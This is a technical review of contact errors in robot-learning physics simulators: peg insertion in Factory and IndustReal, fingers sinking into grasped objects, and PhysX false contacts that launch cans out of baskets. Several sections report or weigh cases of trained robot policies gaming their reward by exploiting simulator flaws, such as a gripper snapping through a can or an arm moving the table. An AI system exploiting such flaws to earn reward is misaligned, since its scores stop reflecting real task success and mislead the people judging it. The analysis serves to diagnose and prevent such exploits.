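IndustReal's simulated tasks run on Factory (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022), a set of contact routines and robot tasks that NVIDIA added to PhysX and Isaac Gym. The *Factory* paper reports that earlier simulations of assembly mostly avoided narrow gaps. Simulations in MuJoCo typically used clearances of 0.5 to 10 mm, and those in PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, used about 1 mm. A real 4 mm peg has a clearance of about 0.1 mm.

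Ordinary collision geometry handles such gaps badly. A convex hull closes the hole. If the socket is built from several convex pieces instead, the contact normals can be wrong, which makes the peg snag. A triangle mesh follows the shape closely, but triangles have no thickness, so once one surface has passed through another, the engine has trouble computing how to separate them.

Factory uses a signed distance field, which stores the distance to a part's surface at points throughout a box around the part. The distance is negative inside the part. The engine then proceeds as follows:

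1. Before the simulation starts, it computes the field on a grid, typically with at least 256 cells along each side.
2. During the simulation, it takes each triangle on the other part and searches for the point on it that lies closest to the first part or deepest inside it. This gives one contact per triangle. The direction in which the field rises fastest gives the contact normal.
3. It groups contacts with similar normals into patches and discards most of them, favouring deep contacts and patches that cover a large area. For a peg in a hole, this reduces 576 contacts to an average of 46.
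4. A Gauss-Seidel solver computes the forces at the remaining contacts.

For a socket 50 mm across, 256 cells give a spacing of 0.2 mm, about twice the clearance of a real 4 mm peg. This spacing causes little error in the walls because the engine interpolates between grid points, which reproduces a flat wall exactly and misplaces the wall of a 4 mm round hole by only about 0.002 mm. But interpolation blurs sharp edges over roughly one cell, including the rim of the hole, where the peg usually makes first contact.

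Measuring the depth of an overlap accurately does not prevent the overlap. In the peg scene, Narang and colleagues used time steps of 1/60 of a second, with four solver passes to correct positions and one to correct velocities, so some overlap can remain. Fast movement makes this worse, because a peg moving at 10 cm/s travels 1.7 mm in one of these steps, or 0.8 mm in IndustReal's shorter steps of 1/120 of a second. In its blog post about IndustReal, *Transferring Industrial Robot Assembly Tasks from Simulation to Reality*, NVIDIA calls small overlaps unavoidable in most simulators, especially when they run in real time.

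Thin walls add another risk, as they may have in OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena. Once a point passes the middle of a wall, the far side is the nearest surface, so the engine pushes the point out that way.

Badly made part models cause overlap that no solver can remove. Narang and colleagues found that the public models of an RJ45 network plug and its socket intersected when assembled. They supply 60 models of their own, including nuts, bolts and pegs that match industrial tolerances.

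They also write that simulation developers commonly see reinforcement learning agents exploit any inaccuracy, and they treat their success in training a robot to tighten nuts as qualitative evidence that the engine is robust. That argument is weak, because an agent that had found a way to push the nut through the thread would have succeeded too. The simulated contact forces also agreed well with published real-world values, which is better evidence because such agreement would be unlikely if the nut had been slipping through the bolt.

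### The simulation-aware policy update

Tang and colleagues accept that some overlap will occur and change how much the policy learns from it. Their method, the simulation-aware policy update, uses the deepest overlap between the plug (their word for any part that goes into or onto another) and its socket to adjust an episode's return, which is its total reward:

1. Sample 1,000 points on the surface of the plug and inside it.
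2. Move the points to the plug's current position relative to the socket.
3. Find the nearest point on the socket's surface for each sampled point. If the sampled point lies inside the socket's material, the distance between the two is its depth.
4. Take the greatest depth, d.
5. If d is more than 1 mm, leave the episode's return out of the policy update.
6. Otherwise, multiply the return by 1 − tanh(d/s), where s is a scale that sets how quickly the weight falls.

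The function tanh is 0 at zero overlap and rises towards 1 as the overlap grows, so an episode without overlap keeps its full return. Tang and colleagues don't publish the value of s. If s equals the 1 mm limit, an episode keeps 90% of its return at an overlap of 0.1 mm and 54% at 0.5 mm. If s is 0.5 mm, it keeps 80% and 24%. The choice of s matters because 0.5 mm is twice the free space beside a centred peg.

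Discarding an episode in which the parts overlap neither reinforces nor discourages the overlap, because the policy learns nothing from that episode. Reducing the episode's return instead gives the overlap a lower return than a clean insertion that was otherwise just as good.

Multiplying the return by a weight that shrinks as overlap grows discourages overlap only if the return is positive. If the return were negative, a smaller weight would bring it closer to zero, so overlap would increase the return. IndustReal's distance reward is positive whenever the average distance is below one unit, so this isn't a problem if the code measures distance in metres, but it would be if the code used millimetres.

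The depth measure can miss some overlaps. In a wall thinner than 2 mm, no point can be more than 1 mm from a surface, so a peg could pass through without triggering the filter, though the weight would still reduce its return. It is also unclear when the check happens. Tang and colleagues write that they check each episode, and their algorithm takes a single position of the plug. If they check only the final position, a peg that cuts through the wall and comes to rest inside the hole without overlap keeps its full return. One of their tables also defines d as the mean depth instead of the maximum. If a peg overlaps the wall along only one side, the mean over all the sampled points would be far smaller than the maximum.

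### Four ways to train the same policy

To test the update, Tang and colleagues trained peg-insertion policies in four ways: without overlap information, with only the 1 mm filter, with only the weight, and with both. They ran each policy in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed, and recorded the deepest overlap in every trial. They computed success rates for trials with overlaps below 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 mm, and for all trials.

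The policy with both the filter and the weight succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the overlap limit. The other three policies succeeded in at most 40%, both under the strictest limit and when every success was counted.

The baseline scored poorly both when successes with overlapping parts counted and under the strict limit. If it had learned to push pegs through walls, it should have scored well in the first case and much worse in the second. The test therefore shows that the update helped the policy learn to insert pegs, but not that the baseline had relied on this exploit.

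The baseline may still have exploited overlap without completing the task, because the reward also increases as the peg gets closer to its target. Suppose a peg is stuck on the rim of the hole at an average distance of 10 mm from its target. If pressing it into the socket's material reduces that distance to 9 mm, the reward rises by about 1 point per step. After ten steps, the added reward exceeds the bonus for a successful insertion. A policy could therefore learn to keep pressing and never find the hole. Comparing the baseline's reward in trials with deep and shallow overlaps would show whether it exploited overlap, but Tang and colleagues report only success rates.

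Overlap could also hinder learning even if the agent never exploits it. When the engine pushes overlapping parts apart, a tiny difference in position can change where the peg goes, so the same action earns very different rewards. Giving those episodes less weight would make the remaining ones more informative. This fits NVIDIA's post, which describes the update as a way to tell the robot when the simulation is reliable.

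Neither explanation easily accounts for the size of the jump. With a scale of 1 mm, the weight alone cuts the return of any episode above the 1 mm limit to less than a quarter. Removing these episodes entirely seems a small further step, yet it raised success from at most 40% to about 85%. Part of the difference may come from chance in training. In Henderson and colleagues' experiment with HalfCheetah, runs that differed only in their random seed gave significantly different results. Tang and colleagues describe five seeds for testing but do not mention repeated training runs. Thousands of trials give a precise success rate for one policy, but not for another trained the same way.

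Insertion success was also sensitive to changes unrelated to overlap. The training method's two other new parts are the distance reward and a curriculum that makes the starting positions harder as the policy improves. Tang and colleagues varied one part at a time.

| Training method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Full method | 88.6% |
| No curriculum | 66.8% |
| Conventional curriculum, with a single starting height at each stage | 32.4% |
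| Reward based on 13 reference points along three axes | 54.2% |
| Reward based on 4 reference points along one axis | 15.4% |
| No overlap information, filter only, or weight only | At most 40% |

Using a different curriculum lowered the score about as much as removing the overlap update did, so a low score without the update is weak evidence that the agent was exploiting overlap in the engine. The curriculum moves the peg sideways at the start of an episode only if the peg begins above the hole, because a shift of several millimetres inside the hole would embed it in the socket.

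A more direct test would run both the baseline policy and the policy trained with the full update using more solver passes and a shorter time step. If the baseline's success rate fell sharply while the other policy's held steady, the baseline must have depended on errors in the contact calculation. Tang and colleagues changed how the policy learned from overlap without changing how much overlap the engine allowed.

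### Where the claim of exploitation comes from

Tang and colleagues justify the update by saying that an agent can exploit inaccurate collision dynamics to maximise reward, and so learn policies that are unlikely to work on a real robot. They cite a 2019 article by Muratore, Gienger and Peters, *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, for this claim, which is their reason for running the experiment rather than one of its findings.

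They show a peg overlapping a hole, but describe the overlap as a transient event between parts with low-quality meshes. The picture documents a contact artifact, but nothing indicates that training made it more common. Narang and colleagues make a similar remark, which they present as shared experience among developers, without a citation. The reward clearly creates an incentive to push a peg through a wall, and the engine's overlaps may be large enough to make this possible, but evidence that a policy learned to do it is missing.

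### Results on the real robot

Tang and colleagues report success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 hardware trials. The 99% figure is for picking up pegs, which succeeded in 158 of 160 attempts and did not involve the overlap update. Insertion alone succeeded in 100 of 120 attempts (83%). The robot succeeded in 107 of 120 attempts (89%) when it had to pick up, carry and insert each part.

Pegs were the hardest parts to insert. With errors of up to 2 mm in the observed target position, the real robot inserted 46 of 60 pegs (77%), while the policy succeeded 86.8% of the time in simulation with errors of the same size. A policy that relied on parts passing through walls would probably have done far worse on the real robot. When the robot failed to start a part in its hole, the part had almost always slipped in the gripper. When it started a part but could not push it all the way in, the part had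 almost always wedged.

None of the hardware tests isolates the effect of the overlap update. Tang and colleagues compared the robot with and without an action integrator, which adds each movement command to the previous target position instead of the arm's current position. The integrator reduced the arm's final position error to about 2 mm. They also compared policies trained with and without artificial damping in the simulator. They did not report running the baseline insertion policy on the robot.

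Testing that policy on 60 insertions would match the existing peg test. If the baseline's success rate fell by much more than ten points from simulation to reality, that would suggest it had relied on overlap. A similar drop for both policies would suggest that the update mainly made training easier. But the baseline succeeds at most 40% of the time in simulation, so even a large relative drop would be hard to measure in 60 attempts.

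### Later insertion systems

Researchers still use Factory's contact method. Some recent systems limit overlap between parts at the start of an episode, or reduce the reward for insertion depth when the peg is misaligned.

Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained a robot hand to fit a cap on a bottle, a plunger into a syringe and a cap on a marker. They used signed distance fields, time steps of 1/120 of a second and 16 solver passes for the parts' positions. The engine generated contacts once surfaces were within 5 mm of each other, which gave the solver a chance to stop the parts before they overlapped.

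Their episodes begin with both parts already in the hand. Pei and colleagues take the starting positions from a picture of a human hand, and copying these directly usually makes the parts overlap the robot's fingers. They therefore hold the hand still and push each part with a random force and torque for two time steps while the engine resolves the contacts. To aim for a displacement Δp over N steps of length h, they apply an acceleration of

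2·Δp/(h²·N·(N + 1)).

For a displacement of 5 mm, the acceleration is 24 m/s². A free part would be moving at 0.4 m/s after the two steps, so Pei and colleagues set all velocities to zero before the episode begins. This also removes any speed the parts gained when the engine pushed them out of an overlap, so a policy cannot exploit that speed. Parts can still overlap later in the episode.

The goal reward in this system depends only on the relative position and angle of the two parts, and an additional reward covers how the fingers hold them. If the parts are otherwise perfectly placed, a sideways error of 1 mm reduces the goal reward by 12%. A policy would therefore lose little reward by forcing the parts together off-centre, if the engine allowed it. The policies completed 48 of 60 assemblies on the real hand, which shows that they did not generally depend on forcing misaligned parts together.

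In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) train policies for much tighter fits. They use Factory in Isaac Lab, a newer NVIDIA framework for robot learning, with holes of five shapes and clearances from 2 mm down to 0.02 mm. They also describe two successors to IndustReal: AutoMate, which combines policies trained on separate assemblies into one that can perform 20 of them, and FORGE, which gives the policy force readings and limits the forces it may use. A force limit could also discourage overlap, since pressing harder tends to push parts deeper into each other, but Ma and colleagues present it as a way to handle uncertain positions and dynamics.

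Their own reward has no overlap term. Instead, they multiply the reward for depth by

exp(−κ·e),

where e is the peg's sideways distance from its target and κ sets how quickly the factor falls. For shapes other than circles, the policy earns this part of the reward only if the peg is also turned to roughly the right angle. A peg that goes down well off-centre therefore earns little for its depth.

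This discourages large shortcuts but not necessarily small ones. With κ at 1 per millimetre, for example, a peg 2 mm off-centre would keep 14% of the depth reward, while one 0.1 mm off-centre would keep 90%. If the hole has a clearance of 0.02 mm, that 0.1 mm error puts the peg's side inside the wall. The factor also does not apply to the reward's bonuses for reaching certain depths.

Ma and colleagues introduced the factor to make learning easier, not to prevent overlap, but their comparison suggests that the peg could not easily pass through the simulated socket. They trained policies to insert a hexagonal peg with a clearance of 0.1 mm, using a reward based on reference points that encouraged the peg to move down before it was aligned. This reward should have been enough if the peg could easily have passed through the socket, but success stayed near zero throughout training. With the new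 reward, success reached 98.2%. An older reward also reached 96.5%, but only after the policy had first trained on a shallower target.

Results on the real robot also suggest that the policies did not rely on overlap. At a clearance of 0.02 mm, policies with force readings inserted round pegs in 20 of 20 attempts and L-shaped pegs in 18 of 20. In a simulated test at the same clearance, the success rates were 93.5% and 68.2%. A policy that relied on overlap would do better in simulation than in reality, but Ma and colleagues found the opposite. The comparison is rough because the simulated test included random errors in the observations and varied friction and control stiffness, which may have made it harder than the test on the robot.

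## Grasping with fingers that sink into or stick to objects

Simulated fingers that sink into an object can hold it up when a real hand would drop it. Researchers usually count a simulated grasp as successful if the object stays in the hand for a set time after the lift. Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands mentions one method that requires 20 seconds and another that requires half a second. A policy rewarded for passing such a test benefits from anything that keeps the object up, including errors in the physics engine.

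### Extra grip from overlap

A single contact point does not resist twisting, but a fingertip that sinks in can gain more of them. Some collision routines still report one point for it, while others report a contact for every corner or triangle inside the object. For a round fingertip of radius r at depth d, these contacts can spread over a circle of radius

√(2·r·d − d²).

With r = 8 mm and d = 2 mm, the circle's radius is 5.3 mm. If the fingertip presses with 5 N and the friction coefficient is 0.5, contacts around the edge of the circle can resist a twisting torque of up to 13 N·mm. Two such fingertips can hold a 100 g object level when they grip it 1 cm from its centre of mass, because this requires a torque of only about 10 N·mm. With single-point contacts, the object would swing down.

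Real rubber fingertips also flatten and resist twisting, so the artifact is partly realistic for soft fingers but is an error for hard plastic ones.

Deeper overlap can trap the object. A contact can only push, but if a finger is embedded in a handle made of several convex pieces, two of the pieces can push on the finger from opposite sides. The object then hangs from the finger even if the hand does not squeeze.

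*Dexonomy* (2025), a method for generating many types of grasp, tests each grasp in MuJoCo by applying six external forces to a 100 g object. It fails any grasp with more than 1 cm of penetration, because deep overlap can stop the object from moving, which could let the grasp pass the test.

*DexTOG* (2025), which generates grasps for particular tasks, sets a grasp's stability score to zero if penetration exceeds 0.5 cm. GraspTTA, an earlier method it was compared with, averaged 0.83 cm of penetration on familiar objects and 0.92 cm on new ones.

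*Learning joint reconstruction of hands and manipulated objects* (2019) provides some evidence that overlap helps hold objects. The method estimates the shapes of a hand and an object from a photograph, and its estimates overlapped by an average of 9 mm on synthetic images and 19 mm on real ones. Reducing the overlap consistently made the grasps from synthetic images less stable in a physics simulation, though a moderate reduction did not have this effect on those from real images. The synthetic grasps may instead have become less stable because pushing a hand out of an object can leave a gap where a finger should touch.

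### Squeezing without a cost

According to *A High-Fidelity Simulation Framework for Grasping Stability Analysis in Human Casualty Manipulation* (2024), a grasp in a rigid-body engine holds as long as friction can balance the part of the load that acts along the contact surface.

Under Coulomb's law, squeezing ten times harder raises the friction limit tenfold. The limit rises less for a soft fingertip. In the standard theory of elastic contact, the area where a rubber ball touches a flat surface grows with the force to the power of 2/3. If friction is proportional to that area, the same squeeze increases it only 4.6 times. A rigid simulated object cannot crack or dent, so a policy can squeeze as hard as the motors allow unless the reward penalises effort. Abuelsamen found an effort penalty in only about half of the 21 methods for turning an object within the hand.

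Some designers deliberately add grip. According to Abuelsamen, a method called ManipTrans sets friction above its real value instead of modelling how skin deforms.

Squeezing an object hard is consistent with Coulomb's law, but the solver can create a contact artifact by adding squeezing force that the motors do not supply. Le Lidec and colleagues found such internal forces in PGS solvers. Abuelsamen notes that these forces disappear only once the object slides, so they can help keep it from starting to slide. If two fingers press on an object with 1 N each and the friction coefficient is 0.5, they can hold about 100 g. If the solver adds 2 N on each side, they can hold about 300 g.

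*Leveraging Contact Forces for Learning to Grasp* (2018) used ODE, an engine with hard contacts, on the grounds that soft contacts may be less realistic for complex manipulation. Hard contacts should reduce sinking, but ODE's usual fast solver is a form of PGS, which can add internal forces.

### When a held object slowly slips

Simulated friction can also be too weak. The creep that moved a standing robot's feet in MuJoCo also affects objects in a hand. If n contacts share the object's weight equally and the fingers are much heavier than the object, the creep formula for feet becomes

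v = (1 − p)·τ·g/(2·n·i),

where p is again the impedance, τ the time constant and i the value of impratio. With two contacts, p = 0.95, τ = 0.02 seconds and impratio at its default of 1, the object slips at about 2.5 mm/s. It moves 1.2 mm in half a second and 5 cm in 20 seconds, so the same grasp could pass a short test and fail a long one. Raising impratio to 100 cuts the slip over 20 seconds to half a millimetre.

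The formula does not include the squeezing force. A tighter grip raises the friction limit but hardly slows the creep, so a policy that must hold an object for a long time does better by supporting it from below, which would also work on a real robot.

*GRIP* (2025), a dataset of simulated grasps of rigid and soft objects, uses a different approximation. Its simulator smooths the change between sticking and sliding, with a threshold of 1 mm/s. If friction rises in proportion to speed up to that threshold, an object that needs half of the available friction slides at 0.5 mm/s, or 1 cm in 20 seconds. Here, squeezing twice as hard does help, halving the speed. *GRIP* tests each grasp for only 0.1 seconds in each of six directions, so creep below the threshold moves the object less than 0.1 mm per direction.

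Long time steps can make a simulated hand drop an object. Abuelsamen describes an experiment in which Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held it in each engine. This limit differed by a factor of 500 between engines and was highest in MuJoCo. Erez and colleagues also wrote MuJoCo, and they acknowledge that better tuning might help the game engines in the comparison.

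### The gripper that snapped into place

In *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping*, Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues (2019) give the clearest report of a trained gripper exploiting a contact error. They trained a simulated Baxter robot with a two-fingered gripper to pick up household objects, such as a soup can or a mustard bottle, from a chosen direction. The robot used a wrist camera to guide five movements of up to 5 cm along each axis, then closed the gripper and lifted. It received a reward if it still held the object after the lift and a penalty if it had displaced the object beforehand.

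The model learned to press the gripper down on top of the object until the gripper snapped into place around it, instead of lowering the fingers on either side. This would not work on real cans and boxes because they are too rigid.

Iqbal and colleagues blame a deficiency in the physics engine. Their simulator can run either PhysX or FleX, an engine that builds objects from particles, and they don't specify which one produced the snap. In an engine that separates bodies along the shortest way out, the snap could work as follows:

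1. A fingertip lands on top of the can, 3 mm in from the edge.
2. The arm keeps pushing, and the fingertip sinks into the can.
3. Once the fingertip is more than 3 mm deep, the nearest surface is the side of the can instead of the top.
4. The engine pushes the fingertip out sideways, which leaves it beside the can, ready to grasp.

The snap could earn reward because it ended with the can between the fingers. The evidence that training selected for the snap is that Iqbal and colleagues say the model learned to exploit the engine. The model trained on attempts by a partly random policy, so it probably learned the value of pressing down from attempts in which the snap had happened by chance. Iqbal and colleagues do not report how often the snap occurred or how deep the fingers sank.

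To fix this, they added a penalty for contact forces on the fingertips before the robot tries to grasp, which changes the reward but not the engine. Their simulator lets users switch between PhysX and FleX during a run, so they could easily have checked whether the snap depended on the engine. They also tested removing image augmentation, dropout and extra training targets, but give no success rate without the force penalty.

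On the real robot, success rates ranged from 33% for grasping the soup can from above to 100% for grasping the mustard bottle from above, so the final policies did not generally rely on the snap. Grasping the soup can from above worked better in reality than in simulation, where incorrect friction made the gripper slip off the curved surface.

*DexRepNet++* (2026), a method for training robot hands, includes a penalty in its grasping reward based on how deep the hand is inside the object or the table. This targets the problem more precisely than a force penalty, which also discourages harmless touches. But Abuelsamen warns that a policy can learn to score well on a measure without having the property it is meant to capture, so researchers should not judge a policy by a measure that was part of its reward.

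### Success rates that include overlapping grasps

*D-Grasp* (Christen, Kocabas and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated human-like hand to pick up an object and move it to a target position. The policy uses a single example of a hand pose on the object. Its contact reward has one term for the share of intended contacts that the fingers reach and another for the force they exert.

According to Abuelsamen, Christen and colleagues warn in their appendix that an example pose in which the hand sinks deep into the object can raise the success rate, because the object becomes "entangled within the hand mesh" and cannot fall. They therefore advise readers to interpret success rates together with other measures. Their warning concerns the example poses and does not show that their policy learned to trap objects.

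They also write that physics simulation ensures that hand and object do not overlap. Abuelsamen points out that the simulator used simplified shapes and that the penetration reported inside the simulator was zero. The overlap volume the paper reports comes from a single frame, which Christen and colleagues remeasured with more detailed shapes and without running the physics.

Abuelsamen also describes a handover experiment by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues, in which a trained robot hand takes an object from another hand that holds still. With one object, in some cases the object passed through the giver's hand because the simulator failed to resolve the collisions. The reported 94% success rate for that object includes these cases, whether or not training favoured them. The survey does not give the rate without them.

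The same grasps can also score differently in another physics engine. Two-handed grasps generated by the BimanGrasp method had a reported success rate of 54% in Isaac Gym. When researchers developing another method tested the same grasps in MuJoCo, about half as many succeeded, and the overlap exceeded 1 cm. They also used a lower friction coefficient, so the engine may not be the only cause of the drop.

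### How rarely researchers measure contact quality

Abuelsamen's survey found that only 12% of the methods it could assess on this point report anything about whether contact is physically plausible. No paper reports how far the hand sank into the object under the same physics that the policy ran in. Of the 21 methods for turning an object within the hand, three reward or penalise some property of hand-object contact, but none includes penetration in the policy's reward.

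Abuelsamen treats these figures as lower bounds because the survey may have missed values stated in the papers. A language model helped with the reading, but Abuelsamen rechecked the penetration entries against the papers.

Objects can overlap in any physics engine with soft contact, and in hard-contact engines that stop the solver early. Some researchers nevertheless don't measure penetration because they assume the engine prevents it. ArtiGrasp, a method for two-handed manipulation, omits the measurement on the grounds that its baselines run in a physics simulation and so show no penetration.

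Abuelsamen proposes reporting the maximum and average penetration over 100 simulated attempts, along with the share of frames in which penetration exceeds 2 mm. The code for this measurement should not be used in training. The 2 mm threshold is only a convention. Recorded human grasps in GRAB, a motion-capture dataset, overlap their objects by an average of 3.25 mm under a similar measurement, so a strict 2 mm limit could reject grasps that people used.

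Visible overlap does not always mean the contact model is faulty. When DeXtreme, a system for turning a cube in a robot hand, replayed real movements in simulation, the hand and cube overlapped. Abuelsamen notes that errors in the recorded positions caused this, although others often cite the case as a contact model failure.

### Objects that stick to an open gripper

A simulated contact can also last too long. If a fingertip has sunk 10 mm into an object and the gripper opens at 5 cm/s, the contact lasts another 0.2 seconds while the fingertip withdraws. A finger hooked inside the object's collision geometry may not come free at all.

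In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found objects that stayed attached for longer. They used SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step, to audit several robot benchmarks, including RoboLab, which runs on PhysX. They tested two large pretrained robot policies, π0.5-DROID and GR00T N1.7-DROID, for 2,400 episodes each.

SimuGuard flagged an episode if the object was touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opened and then moved at least 10 cm with them within 2 seconds. It flagged 179 of the 4,800 episodes, or 3.7%. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 of the flagged clips by eye and found that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10. In one, a plate rose 10 cm with a single finger of a fully open gripper. In another, a drill hung from a finger beyond the edge of the table.

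If the 20 clips were a random sample, between 30% and 70% of the flagged episodes contain a real error, or 1.1% to 2.6% of all episodes. The rule could also have missed objects that stuck more briefly or moved less than 10 cm.

Zhou and colleagues did not trace or fix the cause. A hooked finger could explain a drill hanging from an open gripper, but so could a false contact or another fault in the simulation. SimuGuard can replay an episode with one engine setting changed, so replaying the same recordings this way could help show which explanation is right.

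Sticking does not seem to have raised the policies' scores. Excluding the flagged episodes raises the success rate from 28.1% to 29.2% for π0.5 and from 8.8% to 9.1% for GR00T. At least nine in ten of the flagged episodes must have been failures for both rates to rise this much. That makes sense for tasks where the robot has to put something down, because an object stuck to the gripper never reaches its place.

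There is no evidence that the policies learned to use the effect. Both have DROID in their names, which is a collection of recordings from real robot arms, and objects do not stick to a real arm's open gripper. An agent trained in RoboLab with a reward for lifting might learn to use the effect, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

### The arm that moved the table

In an often-repeated anecdote from 2018, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. The story is usually told in a single sentence credited to Chopra, with no details of the engine, the table's mass or the friction settings. The behaviour therefore cannot be traced to a particular setting, but the physics limits the possible explanations.

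The table must have been free to move, because neither high friction nor a faulty contact could have shifted a table fixed to the simulated world. Ordinary friction is enough to keep the block from slipping on the moving table, as long as the table accelerates at no more than μ·g, or 4.9 m/s² for a friction coefficient μ of 0.5.

A reward based only on the block's position would not depend on whether the arm moved the block or the table. According to the Farama Foundation, FetchPush, a standard block-pushing task, defines its goal by the block's position, but it is unclear whether Chopra's arm was performing that task.

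The unfixed table is therefore the best explanation, and the behaviour results from a flaw in the design of the environment, like box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. A real arm could do the same if the table weren't bolted down. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 between table and floor, pushing a 20 kg table takes about 100 N, which a simulated arm can easily supply if its motors have no realistic force limit.

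A contact error could still have made the table easier to push, for example if the arm sank into the tabletop and the engine forced the two apart. Fixing the table in place would stop the behaviour with or without such an error, so it would not reveal the cause. An experimenter would have to leave it loose and check whether the forces from the arm, the block and the floor account for the table's motion.

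## False contacts that throw objects out of containers

The SimuGuard audit, which found objects stuck to open grippers, also found objects that flew out of a container just after a robot placed them there. In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues traced this fault to one constant in PhysX. They tested finished policies and did not show that any had learned to exploit the fault, so it is not a known contact exploit. The fault also occurs with a hand-written control program, which involves no training.

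Zhou and colleagues use "contact artifact" only for motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's touch nor gravity explains. This excludes a finger that sinks slowly into a block, so "ejection" is a clearer name for what they measured.

### One can in one basket

Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX through a simulator called SAPIEN. In its Place Can Basket task, the robot has to put a can into a basket. In one episode, LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions, put the can in the basket and opened the gripper. The can was drifting at 0.2 m/s and no part of the robot was touching it. One 4-millisecond physics step later, it was moving at 22 m/s. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

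The can weighs 10 g, so it gained

½ × 0.01 × 22² = 2.4 joules,

enough to carry it about 25 m straight up without air resistance. The jump is too brief for the camera to record, so a viewer would see the can in flight without seeing the cause.

In this extreme case, 37 of LingBot-VA's 90 attempts at the task contained an ejection. The can typically gained 5.7 m/s in the most violent step of those 37 attempts, with gains ranging from 0.53 to 21.6 m/s.

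Ejections cluster in five tasks where the robot puts objects into thin-walled containers or stacks bowls. In these tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included an ejection, compared with 12 of its 146 failures in the other 45 tasks.

PhysX also ejects cans during RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, even though the script has the exact position of every object. The benchmark runs this demonstration first and skips any starting scene in which it fails. It skipped 22 scenes of the can task, and PhysX ejected a can in 16 of those demonstrations. The fault therefore influenced both which scenes the policy was tested on and its score.

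### Recording, replaying and changing one setting

SimuGuard records the motor commands, the motion of every body and all contacts at each physics step. It then looks for an object that touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in a single 4-millisecond step, which is an acceleration almost nine times that of gravity. The object must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards.

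SimuGuard uses two further filters to avoid flagging ordinary motion. An object that drops 20 cm reaches 2 m/s, so SimuGuard flags it only if it exceeds 1.5 times that speed, about 3 m/s. It also ignores an object that moves with something the robot is pushing, such as bread inside a basket.

SimuGuard repeats the episode exactly to find the cause of an ejection. It cannot start from a saved moment just before the ejection, because users cannot save the contact information that PhysX carries from step to step. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* advises restarting from the beginning for this reason. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and repeats every recorded command. In a check of 96 failed episodes, all 2.42 million steps matched the recordings bit for bit.

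Researchers can then repeat an episode with one setting changed, starting 0.1 seconds before the first ejection. Everything up to that point is identical, so any later difference comes from the change. When Zhou and colleagues instead changed a setting from the first step, some failed episodes that had no ejection also became successes, probably because the change had altered the grasp.

Switching late gave clearer results. The most direct change capped the speed at which PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart. With a cap of 1 m/s, 18 of the 21 can-task failures with an ejection became successes, and the can's median top speed was 1.39 m/s. With a can ten times heavier, 14 became successes and the top speed was 3.72 m/s. With more solver passes, 12 became successes and the top speed was 11.20 m/s.

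### How PhysX found an overlap that did not exist

The can's collision geometry has 22 convex pieces and the basket's has 54. PhysX finds the closest points of two nearby pieces with the Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi (GJK) algorithm from 1988. GJK works on the difference shape, which is formed by subtracting every point of one piece from every point of the other. The distance from this shape to the origin equals the distance between the pieces. GJK builds a point, line segment, triangle or tetrahedron from corners of the difference shape, then repeatedly keeps the part nearest the origin and adds corners until it can get no closer.

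If the corners of a triangle lie almost on a straight line, rounding errors make its direction unreliable. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, therefore rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The cross product ab × ac has a length of twice the triangle's area, so PhysX rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², however well shaped it is. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm is already too small.

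The test compares a length to the fourth power with 2⁻²³, the relative precision of 32-bit numbers, which has no unit. The same triangle measured in centimetres would give a value 100 million times as large and pass. In scenes measured in metres, the test works for large objects but fails for small pieces of a basket wall. Zhou and colleagues closely examined four can episodes, in which the rejected triangles had sides of 11 to 96 mm. One triangle's value was only about 0.3% below the threshold.

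After rejecting a triangle, PhysX produces the false contact as follows:

1. It continues with one side of the triangle. The distance stops shrinking, so GJK exits early and returns two points that are not the closest ones.
2. This exit skips the check on whether the pieces are near enough to touch.
3. PhysX selects the faces on which the two points lie. One of these is on the far side of its piece, so its contact normal points away from the other piece.
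4. Measured from that face, the other piece appears to be inside. The reported overlap equals the real gap plus the thickness of the piece.

In the 22 m/s episode, the two pieces were 21 mm apart, but PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm. The median reported overlap was 21.5 mm across all 99 ejections in the can task. The median real gap was 15 mm in the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced. PhysX includes the gap in the overlap it reports, so pieces that are farther apart appear to overlap more deeply. This error differs from the one that could push a ramp or peg through a thin wall, because here nothing has entered the wall.

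The evidence for this explanation is strong. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions and reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, four with cans and 16 with stacked bowls. PhysX 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 mm². When they changed only this threshold, the code reported none of the 20 false contacts and still gave the correct depth for four real overlaps. They could not reproduce one other deep contact between bowls this way, so there may be a second cause.

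### From overlap to launch

The correction formula b·d/h gives the launch speed if PhysX removes the whole overlap in one step. For the median overlap of 21.5 mm and a step of 4 milliseconds, with b = 1, it is

0.0215/0.004 = 5.4 m/s.

The median velocity change across the 99 ejections was 4.36 m/s, reasonably close to the formula's estimate. For the most violent episode, however, the formula gives 0.0275/0.004 = 6.9 m/s, less than a third of the recorded speed. Several contacts pushing in different directions could explain the difference. The can has to move almost 3·d to clear two overlaps of depth d whose normals are 140 degrees apart, if it moves along the line halfway between them. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

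NVIDIA has documented that PhysX can launch objects, but it has not documented the false contact. Its *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies that overlap when they are created may "explode" because PhysX tries to remove the overlap in a single time step. The guide recommends capping the speed at which the bodies separate.

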